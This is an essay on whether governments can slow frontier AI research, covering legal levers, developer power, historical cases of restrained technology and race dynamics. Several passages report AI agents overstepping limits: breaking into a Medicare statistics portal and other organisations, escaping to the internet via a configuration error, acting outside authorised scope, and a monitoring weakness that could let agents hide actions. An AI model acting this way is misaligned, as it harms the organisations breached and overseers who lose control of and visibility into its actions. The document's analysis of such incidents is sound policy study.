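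Nationalising a frontier developer would require an act of Congress and a great deal of money. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion after its first day of trading, and buying one company would leave its rivals free to continue. Governments also tend to nationalise companies to get more of what they produce. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Public ownership gives a government the most control over research, but the officials who most want that control may want to use it to speed research up.

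| Lever | Legal basis | Who holds it | Stage it reaches | Speed | Use on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and supply-chain labels | Procurement law | Federal departments | Government use | Days to weeks | Anthropic lost military work and kept its terms |
| Defense Production Act | Act of 1950 | President | Possibly any stage | Days to weeks | Biden required reports; Hegseth only threatened Anthropic |
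| Chip controls | Export and import law | Commerce Department, president | Future training | Months to years | Chinese developers faced shortages but continued |
| Land and grid permits | Zoning, utility and environmental law | Cities, counties, states | Future training | Years | xAI got its permit after training had begun |
| Liability | Tort and copyright law | Courts | Mostly release; some training data | Years | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and continued |
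| Consumer protection | FTC Act | FTC | Mostly release; some finished models | Months to years | Inquiry confirmed in September 2026 |
| Public ownership | New statute, or purchase of shares | Congress and president | Every stage | Months to years | None |

### Could chips and electricity alone slow training?

A government that controlled both chips and electricity could physically stop any training run. In practice, it matters whether the government restricts new capacity or shuts down existing capacity.

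Rationing electricity across the economy would hardly affect training. A hundred thousand chips of the kind described earlier need roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. They would take a month to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and would use about 100 gigawatt-hours, as much as 10,000 American homes use in a year. The United States generates about 40,000 times that much each year, and a frontier developer can outbid most other customers for its share.

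Existing data centres could support large training runs for years even if no new ones were built. With the same 100,000 chips, a developer could complete a run of 10^26 operations every month, or one ten times as large in ten months. Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the developer would still have more than 60,000 of its 100,000 chips after five years, and the month-long run would take about seven weeks.

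A freeze would end growth in computing power, which matters because developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs four- or fivefold each year. But they could delay the effect by moving chips from other work. A developer that used a tenth of its chips for its main training run, and the rest for experiments and customers, could make the run ten times larger by moving them all to training. That would be enough for about a year and a half of growth at the usual rate. The developer would lose sales and run fewer experiments, so research would probably start to slow before the largest runs stopped growing.

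If a government froze only permits for new data centers, companies could still finish the sites they had already started, which often takes a year or two. Freezing chip deliveries would work sooner, because those sites would stand empty. Neither measure would work fast enough to stop a training run next month.

To stop training already under way, the US government would have to cut the power to working data centres. A utility can disconnect a site in minutes, but utility law generally allows this only for reasons such as unpaid bills, safety hazards and grid shortages. The government would need a new statute or a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act. It would also need to know which machines were training a model and which were serving customers, or it would shut down both. If a site ran on its own turbines, the government would have to order the developer to shut them off, because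 the utility could not cut the power.

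## What the developers control

A government that wanted to cut the power to a training run would probably have to ask the developer which machines to switch off. Problems like this lead many people to conclude that developers, not governments, hold the real power over AI research. Their argument goes:

1. Developers alone set the pace of research.
2. They know things that regulators cannot see.
3. Governments depend on their products and investment.
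4. Governments therefore will not, or cannot, command them.

The first three claims are partly true, but the conclusion is too strong. Developers make most of the decisions that matter for a slowdown because no legislature has taken those decisions from them.

### Who sets the pace

Companies slowed parts of their own work several times in 2026, and each decided for itself when to stop and start again. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

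OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

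In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. On 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the company said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also paused training in its riskier environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and error.

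| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's account, with the restart announced 22 days late |
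| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | That customers did not have the model |

Customers cannot tell whether a company is training a model, only whether it has released one. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to finish their repairs before they resumed.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the change, since it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks.

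Developers make equally important decisions about release. In April, Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of the public. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private company made it without public deliberation or accountability.

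The best objection to the first premise is that no developer sets the pace alone. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company that stops for six weeks may therefore give up much of its lead without slowing the frontier much. Anthropic's new policy reflects this by making the decision to pause depend partly on how close its rivals are.

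A company's formal leaders may not control its pace either. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its legal authority to fire Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within days he was back and most of the board was gone. *Silicon Sovereigns* repeats a common verdict that "the money always wins". The board had legal authority over OpenAI but not enough power to enforce its decision, and governments may face the same problem.

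Outsiders also influenced the timing of events in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The government's request for a delay held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, the same length as OpenAI's August pause.

### What the companies know

Developers don't have to publish much of what a regulator would need to judge a model. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and training method. Governments may also know nothing about what a model does inside the company, even when it affects them directly.

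Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked some of the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

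OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

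That was 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record what had happened and at least 29 more to tell the government. Officials then took nine days to pass the news through the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

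Officials also relied on OpenAI's description of the damage. The company's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But ten days later, OpenAI said in its public apology that the model had retrieved credentials (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The company still had no evidence that anyone's medical records had been exposed. Services Australia could check its own logs, but its staff began looking for this intrusion only after OpenAI told them about it.

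Marles called the harm "relatively minor". The case matters more as evidence of how governments learn of such incidents. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. In October, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that its models had not interacted with government systems without authorisation. It based that assurance on a review of its own transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

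Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed or not disclosed. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October.

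METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. A government considering a limit on the pace of AI research would want that estimate. METR was able to make it because Anthropic invited the researchers in, and the company could have refused.

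Stanger thinks overseers that depend on a company's consent will always be weak. Facebook set up an independent Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on what users may post, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which American brokers fund to regulate themselves. Stanger expects that body to have the same weakness. This comparison with Facebook's board is less convincing, because federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, a government agency supervises it, and FINRA can expel members. A standards body with that legal backing would be much harder for a developer to ignore than Facebook's board.

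Most of the secrecy exists because no law forbids it, which is the main weakness of the second premise. Governments could demand the information, as they do from drug companies. On 10 November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose significant penalties. The government, which had depended on OpenAI for information, has kept the review's findings secret, so the public now has a similar dependence on the government.

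A reporting law would have solved only part of the problem in June. If the law had required OpenAI to report a break-in within three days of discovering it, Australia would have heard nearly four weeks earlier. But OpenAI took weeks to notice the break-in, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay. A law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents closely, and someone outside the company would have to check that they did.

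### What governments depend on

Governments already use frontier models widely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a service that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. These figures measure how widely agencies have adopted the models, but an agency may be able to do the same work without them. The Pentagon's trouble giving up Claude is better evidence that some users could not easily switch.

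*Who Governs the Machine*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about control more than ethics. If a company can suspend its service based on its own reading of a contract, it may have a veto over a military operation. The risk is real for models that a company runs on its own servers. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access models the military has installed, so the risk is much smaller once the military has its own copy. The military would still need the company for the next version.

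Stanger puts the biggest cloud companies' expected spending on new infrastructure this year at about $700 billion. That is roughly a sixth of what American businesses invest annually in buildings, equipment, software and research, though AI's share is smaller because some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services or goes abroad. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other investment would have replaced some of it.

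*Politics and Markets* (1977), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, gives the classic account of why this kind of dependence matters. Companies in a market economy decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them to do things, but it usually can't order them to build a factory they expect to be unprofitable. Voters still blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials try to keep businesses confident even without being lobbied. Companies don't need to coordinate to punish a policy they dislike, because the economy suffers when each one cuts its spending to protect itself. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

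Lindblom's account explains why a finance minister might oppose a pause before any developer has complained, but not why business sometimes loses political fights. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), David Vogel described how Congress passed strict environmental and safety laws in the late 1960s and early 1970s despite opposition from large companies. The country depended on business investment then too, but how much political influence this gave companies varied with public anger, the state of the economy and how united the companies were.

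Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen described a newer source of power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Companies such as Amazon and Google directly serve huge numbers of people who rely on them every day, so a politician who threatens the service angers voters as well as the company. But a scandal can turn these customers, who are also citizens, against a company whose products they like.

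Uber's dispute with New York shows both effects. In 2015 the city's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber's cars. The company added a feature to its app that showed customers how long they might wait under his plan, and the city dropped the plan. The city council imposed a cap three years later, after several taxi drivers had killed themselves and public concern about congestion and drivers' pay had grown.

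This kind of power protects a developer's current products much better than its research. Customers noticed at once when Anthropic withdrew Fable in June. If a government stopped the training of Fable's successor, customers could keep using the model they had. Government agencies would also still have their existing software during a pause.

Investment is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown. Investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better models, so an order to stop developing those models could make share prices fall and construction slow within days. If the order prevented an accident, voters might never know. Chesterman argues that developers have made vast parts of the economy depend on their success. If he is right, a slowdown would do more economic damage the longer a government waited.

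### Whether governments can still command them

Singh and Reuel describe how a developer could turn a country's dependence into a threat to leave. They point out that technology contributed 17.7 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, though this figure covers the whole industry, not just AI. A threat to leave the United States would be less credible, because American developers rely on American investors, data centres and staff, and the US government controls exports of the best chips. Australia has less to bargain with than the United States, because it can withhold permits and access to its market but cannot stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas.

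Singh and Reuel also argue that states and companies are not always rivals. Governments strengthen developers by subsidising them, giving them priority for chips or shielding them from competition law, and developers strengthen governments by supplying military software or improving public services. A government can reverse the part of its dependence on developers that its own policies created. The paper's examples come from a few great powers, so they show that these relationships exist but not how common they are.

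American developers have obeyed orders and mostly resisted the government through legal channels. In June, Anthropic took its models offline within hours of a government order, and it sued over the Pentagon's designations. Developers also depend on courts to enforce their contracts, protect their trade secrets and punish anyone who steals their model weights. A company that openly defied a government would put that protection at risk.

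Companies also need permits to build data centres. Australians began to look more closely at these approvals after the Medicare break-in, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The government has not said it will refuse OpenAI a permit over the incident, but a developer that wants to build in a country has a reason to apologise to its parliament, as OpenAI did on 6 October.

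Competition gives governments that want a product a further advantage over any one developer. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, OpenAI announced within about a day that it had agreed to supply classified systems. Competition is much less useful to a government that wants a slowdown, because an order to one developer would send customers and investors to the others.

*Silicon Sovereigns* gives two examples of governments defeating very powerful companies. From 2020 to 2023, China's crackdown on its technology companies wiped trillions of dollars off their market value, and Alibaba split itself into six units. In the nineteenth century, the East India Company had its own army and, by the essay's account, had controlled half of world trade. Britain took over its territories and forces in 1858, but only after a major rebellion and about a century after the company began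 to rule large parts of India. A government's ultimate authority over a company therefore offers little protection if the danger is only months away.

Chesterman's claim that state authority no longer matches the main sources of power describes the positions of Australia and France well. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, a French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch", according to Fried. French users had lost access to an American product because of an American order, and France had no authority over either. The claim is less accurate for the United States. Chesterman says the chokepoints of frontier AI are concentrated in a few companies and jurisdictions, which makes those companies easier for the governments of those jurisdictions to reach.

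### Which decisions belong to the developers

In a free country, people and companies may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so developers have a legal right to make all their current decisions. They have this right for different reasons. The Constitution protects some decisions, such as what a company's scientists say in public, even from Congress. Property and contract law give developers many others, such as whom to hire, but Congress could restrict these. Developers keep others because the government would find it too burdensome to interfere, or because nobody has passed a law on the subject.

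| Decision | Main reason developers make it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| What their scientists publish | Law, including free speech | Very little, except for narrow and serious dangers |
| Which lawful customers to refuse | Law of contract | A statute, or perhaps the Defense Production Act |
| Terms for government use | Dependence, where no rival offers an equal product | Another supplier, or public expertise |
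| How much to invest, and where | Law of property, reinforced by dependence | Subsidies, or a government willing to lose the investment |
| What outside evaluators may examine | Nobody has acted | A law giving inspectors access |
| When to tell a foreign government about a break-in | Nobody has acted in Australia | The reporting rules Australia is considering |
| When to start, pause or resume a training run | Nobody has acted | A licensing law or a power to stop training |
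| How to use a model internally | Mostly that nobody has acted | A law that covers models before release |

The last two decisions matter most for a slowdown, and no special legal protection prevents governments from regulating them. Dependence on developers still discourages legislators from trying. It also affects how well a new law would work, since a government with few experts of its own might have to ask the developer whether a training run was safe enough to continue.

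## Earlier research and technologies that democracies slowed

The claim that governments cannot slow research is much older than frontier AI and can be checked against earlier cases. US authorities have slowed several kinds of research and at least one large technology project, usually by refusing to fund the work. This failed when someone else was willing to fund it, so it would do little to slow frontier AI, which private investors finance. Governments have also slowed private work, but they needed binding law to do so.

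### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned Berg that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz gave up the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

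In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the moratorium with guidelines that called for more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The moratorium lasted seven months, and other genetic research continued throughout.

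The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the scale into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They bound only its own laboratories and the researchers it funded, though other federal agencies soon imposed them on the scientists they funded. Members of Congress who wanted to go further introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Some would have licensed laboratories or halted the research, but none of the bills passed.

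Accounts differ on whether companies had to follow the guidelines. According to the library's history, federal agencies compelled them to. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, most companies complied voluntarily. Johnson's account is more convincing because in 1980 a senator was still proposing a law to require companies to tell the government about their recombinant DNA work.

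Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress and voted to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and biologists and residents objected to the city council. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), and later extended it by three months. Harvard and MIT agreed to comply. The halt covered only experiments requiring the two highest levels of physical containment, so both universities continued their other recombinant DNA work.

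The city meanwhile asked a board of residents, none of whom did biological research, to study the danger. Cambridge Day reports that the members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make the recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) covered every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and let the health commissioner close laboratories that broke the rules.

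Once there was money to be made, some of the teams racing to produce human insulin in bacteria worked around the federal guidelines or broke them. Genentech, a company founded in 1976, built an artificial insulin gene because the guidelines focused on natural DNA, Yi writes. A rival group had to use a high-security laboratory in Britain. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and his team kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach.

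The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. By 1981 it had exempted research with the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that decades of research followed without a documented public health incident, and concludes that high-risk science can advance under careful controls. The history shows that the rules did not cripple the field, but it is poor evidence that they prevented a disaster, because by 1982, as Johnson noted, many people thought scientists had exaggerated the risk.

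### Dangerous viruses and stem cells

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how it might become more dangerous. In 2011 the public learned that teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Three years later, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, a group of scientists called for such work to stop until experts had assessed the risks. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause needed no new law because agencies can choose what to fund, but the White House could only ask researchers with other funding to stop.

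The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue as exceptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposals individually. The NIH had decided that the pause did not cover a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so scientists there built hybrid bat coronaviruses during those years partly with NIH money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new funding pause and told officials to work out how to govern similar research that receives no federal money.

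Moral objections, rather than fear of an accident, led to the limits on embryonic stem cell research. These cells can become any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo. Opponents of abortion objected to government involvement in the research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing colonies of cells. He expected more than 60 lines to be available, but only about 21 proved usable. Privately funded research remained legal.

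California voted to replace the missing federal money in November 2004, when it approved Proposition 71. The measure let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, or about $300 million a year for a decade. By comparison, the NIH spent roughly $40 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Lawsuits delayed the California bonds until 2007. American laboratories with federal grants also had to keep separate equipment for the cells Bush had excluded from funding. Britain, Sweden and Singapore continued to support the research. The restriction slowed some American scientists for more than seven years, until President Obama lifted it in March 2009, but it did not stop the field.

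### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy backed a plan to develop an American supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract to build it, and the government paid most of the cost because the company and the airlines would not take that much risk. Environmental groups objected to sonic booms, which residents of Oklahoma City had heard more than 1,200 times during government tests in 1964. Other critics, led by Senator William Proxmire, objected to the cost. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding, the Senate by 51 to 46, and Boeing abandoned its two unfinished prototypes.

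No private investor took over the project, although Congress had not banned the aircraft. Britain and France continued with Concorde, which began passenger flights in 1976, and the Soviet Union continued with the Tupolev Tu-144. Neither was a commercial success. Supporters of the American project had warned that foreigners would take the market, but the market turned out to be very small.

### Encryption

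Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. American intelligence agencies did not want foreign targets to have strong encryption, so the government classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software with encryption only if it used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying one after another.

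Under these rules, Americans could still legally use strong encryption at home, and foreign companies could sell it abroad. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore overstates the rules' effect when it says they prevented the private sector from developing and using encryption more broadly until 1996.

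Software companies complained that they were losing sales to these rivals, and privacy campaigners challenged the rules in court on free-speech grounds. President Clinton moved most encryption to a milder system of commercial export controls in 1996, and his administration removed most of the remaining limits on ordinary products in January 2000. But the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, because companies had sold a weaker version abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

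### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who paid | Number of sites | Visibility of the harm | Private profit at stake | Rivals abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly the NIH at first | Many laboratories | Hypothetical | Small in 1974, large by 1978 | Many followed similar rules | Seven-month halt, then years of precautions |
| Gain-of-function | Mostly federal agencies | 21 projects | Related accidents, but no epidemic | Very little | Some work continued | Partial pause of three years |
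| Stem cells | Federal government, then California and others | Many laboratories | Clear, but people disagreed about whether it was a harm | Moderate and distant | Continued | Delay for some researchers |
| Supersonic airliner | Mostly the federal government | One main company | Booms that people had heard | Doubtful | Continued | American project ended |
| Encryption | Mostly private companies | Anyone with a computer | Mostly secret | Large | Continued | Weaker exports, then retreat |
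| Frontier AI | Private investors | A few companies | Real incidents, with worse ones predicted | Very large | Continue | No ordered slowdown |

Five cases cannot isolate the effect of five features, especially as the features tend to occur together. The supersonic airliner and encryption, for example, differ in nearly every column of the table. But contrary to common assumptions, the cases do show that restraint is sometimes possible before harm is visible and despite foreign competition. Biologists stopped their experiments over a danger nobody had observed. Foreign competition undermined the encryption rules because foreigners were selling a product that customers wanted, but Concorde put much less pressure on Congress.

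Frontier AI is most like the airliner in how few organisations can do the work, which should make it easier to control than encryption. Its financing and potential profit are more like those of encryption. The recombinant DNA case suggests that timing also matters. Scientists agreed to stop in 1974, four months before Stanford applied for a patent on the technique and nearly two years before Genentech existed. AI companies already have billions of dollars in revenue and investors who expect much more.

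### What public money can and cannot do

Withdrawing a grant is much easier than prohibiting research. Scientists have no general right to public money, so officials do not have to prove in court that an experiment is dangerous. Officials also need fewer inspectors, because applicants describe their plans to get the money. Grants can influence work that the government does not pay for directly. By 1982 the NIH guidelines were mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding, and a university would not risk its other grants for one experiment.

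Control of public money explains much of the success in these cases, but it worked only while government funding was hard to replace. Nobody else funded the airliner after Congress stopped paying for it. When Bush restricted federal grants for stem-cell research, California provided its own funding. Insulin work attracted private investors while the NIH still had strict rules.

Frontier developers hardly need research grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science in American universities, has a budget of roughly $9 billion a year. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend almost 80 times that on infrastructure this year. If the government stopped funding AI research, the next large training run would still go ahead. The cut would mainly hurt universities, including scientists there who study AI safety without working for a developer. It might slow the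 companies years later by leaving them fewer trained researchers to hire.

Even universities are becoming less dependent on the government. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) describes how companies are making up for shrinking public science budgets by providing cloud computing and free use of their models. Conditions on federal grants will matter less to academics who can get computing power from a frontier developer.

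### Slowing work that private investors pay for

Governments have slowed privately funded work when the law required permission for it. In December 2015, Congress barred the FDA from spending money on reviewing proposals to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and it has repeatedly renewed the bar. Because such a trial is illegal without the FDA's permission, blocking the review stops the trial even if it is privately funded. Congress could not stop a frontier AI training run this way, because training runs need no federal permission.

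Nuclear power shows how a permit system can slow a whole industry without banning it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build. That probably overstates the effect of regulation, since high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry in the 1970s and 1980s. AI Impacts adds that each cancelled plant was a lost chance to learn how to build the next one more cheaply. Limits on using a technology can therefore also slow its development.

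The effect would probably be weaker in AI if permits covered only public release, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, while a reactor earns nothing until its owner is allowed to run it.

Cambridge's experience suggests that such rules don't always drive an industry away. The city extended its permits and inspections to biotechnology companies, with stricter requirements than it had first imposed on universities. Biogen opened its first American site there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits, according to Cambridge Day. A city official thinks the clear rules helped attract companies. Being next to Harvard and MIT must have helped too, so the rules may have done little harm rather than attracted companies.

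### Whether the examples are picked to fit

People who favour slowing AI often point to other technologies that societies have held back. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccine trials, among others. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that people make real choices about technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), adds abandoned weapons projects and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

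Collecting examples of restraint can make restraint look common even if it is rare. AI Impacts, which Grace founded, openly selects for restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of its effects on others. Such a collection can help explain how restraint happens, but it cannot be used to estimate how often attempts at restraint succeed, because it leaves out the failures. For that, researchers would have to list attempts before checking their outcomes. The list would include the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes as a failure from which researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons.

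Some of the examples are also doubtful. Grace includes fracking, which several European countries restricted, but it made the United States the world's largest oil producer. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned, and they often assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is right that this hides some cases of restraint, but nobody knows whether there are enough to offset the bias in the lists. The examples show that governments can sometimes slow a valuable technology, but they are not a sound basis for estimating the probability of slowing frontier AI research.

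Both AI Impacts and Maas are cautious about applying their cases to AI. AI Impacts is most unsure whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies it studied. It estimates that cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but the benefits would be spread across the world and no company could collect most of them. A company that builds a better AI model can charge for it. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. Each generation of AI models, by contrast, brings in money that can help pay for the next.

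AI Impacts also warns that a level of control that works for nuclear power may be inadequate for AI. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one developer that evaded the rules would be enough to cause it. Grace would still not call imperfect restraint worthless. She thinks people who worry about AI too often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

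## Whether a slowdown would survive rivals and cheaper training

Even a well-enforced law slows only the developers that a government can reach. Rivals beyond its reach might catch up, and cheaper training might let small developers do what the law had stopped large ones from doing.

### The race argument

Mint gives a short version of the worry about rivals: a pause has little hope of lasting, because the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. People make the same argument about companies. It has four steps:

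1. Rivals will not stop.
2. Being ahead matters a great deal.
3. A developer or country that slows down loses its lead.
4. Slowing down alone is therefore worse than useless, because the danger arrives anyway and a rival controls the technology.

The strength of this argument depends on what each side wants most. The table gives invented payoffs for one player in two standard games, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

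| Game | Player's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than slowing down whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore race and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by slowing down. Trusting the rival to slow down doesn't change this, because racing would still be worth more. If a government imposed a 2-point fine on anyone who raced, racing would be worth 2 points if the rival slowed down and −1 if the rival raced. Slowing down would be worth 3 or 0, so it would be the better choice in both cases.

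In the stag hunt, the game that Landemore and Tang use, no penalty is needed. With these numbers, a player should slow down if the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Real developers and governments choose again every few months, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each side can see when the other breaks a deal, and responds by racing from then on. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both then do better by keeping the deal, as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But if the winner of one round gains permanent control, there is no later round in which to punish it for breaking the deal. Trump seems to see AI this way. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins".

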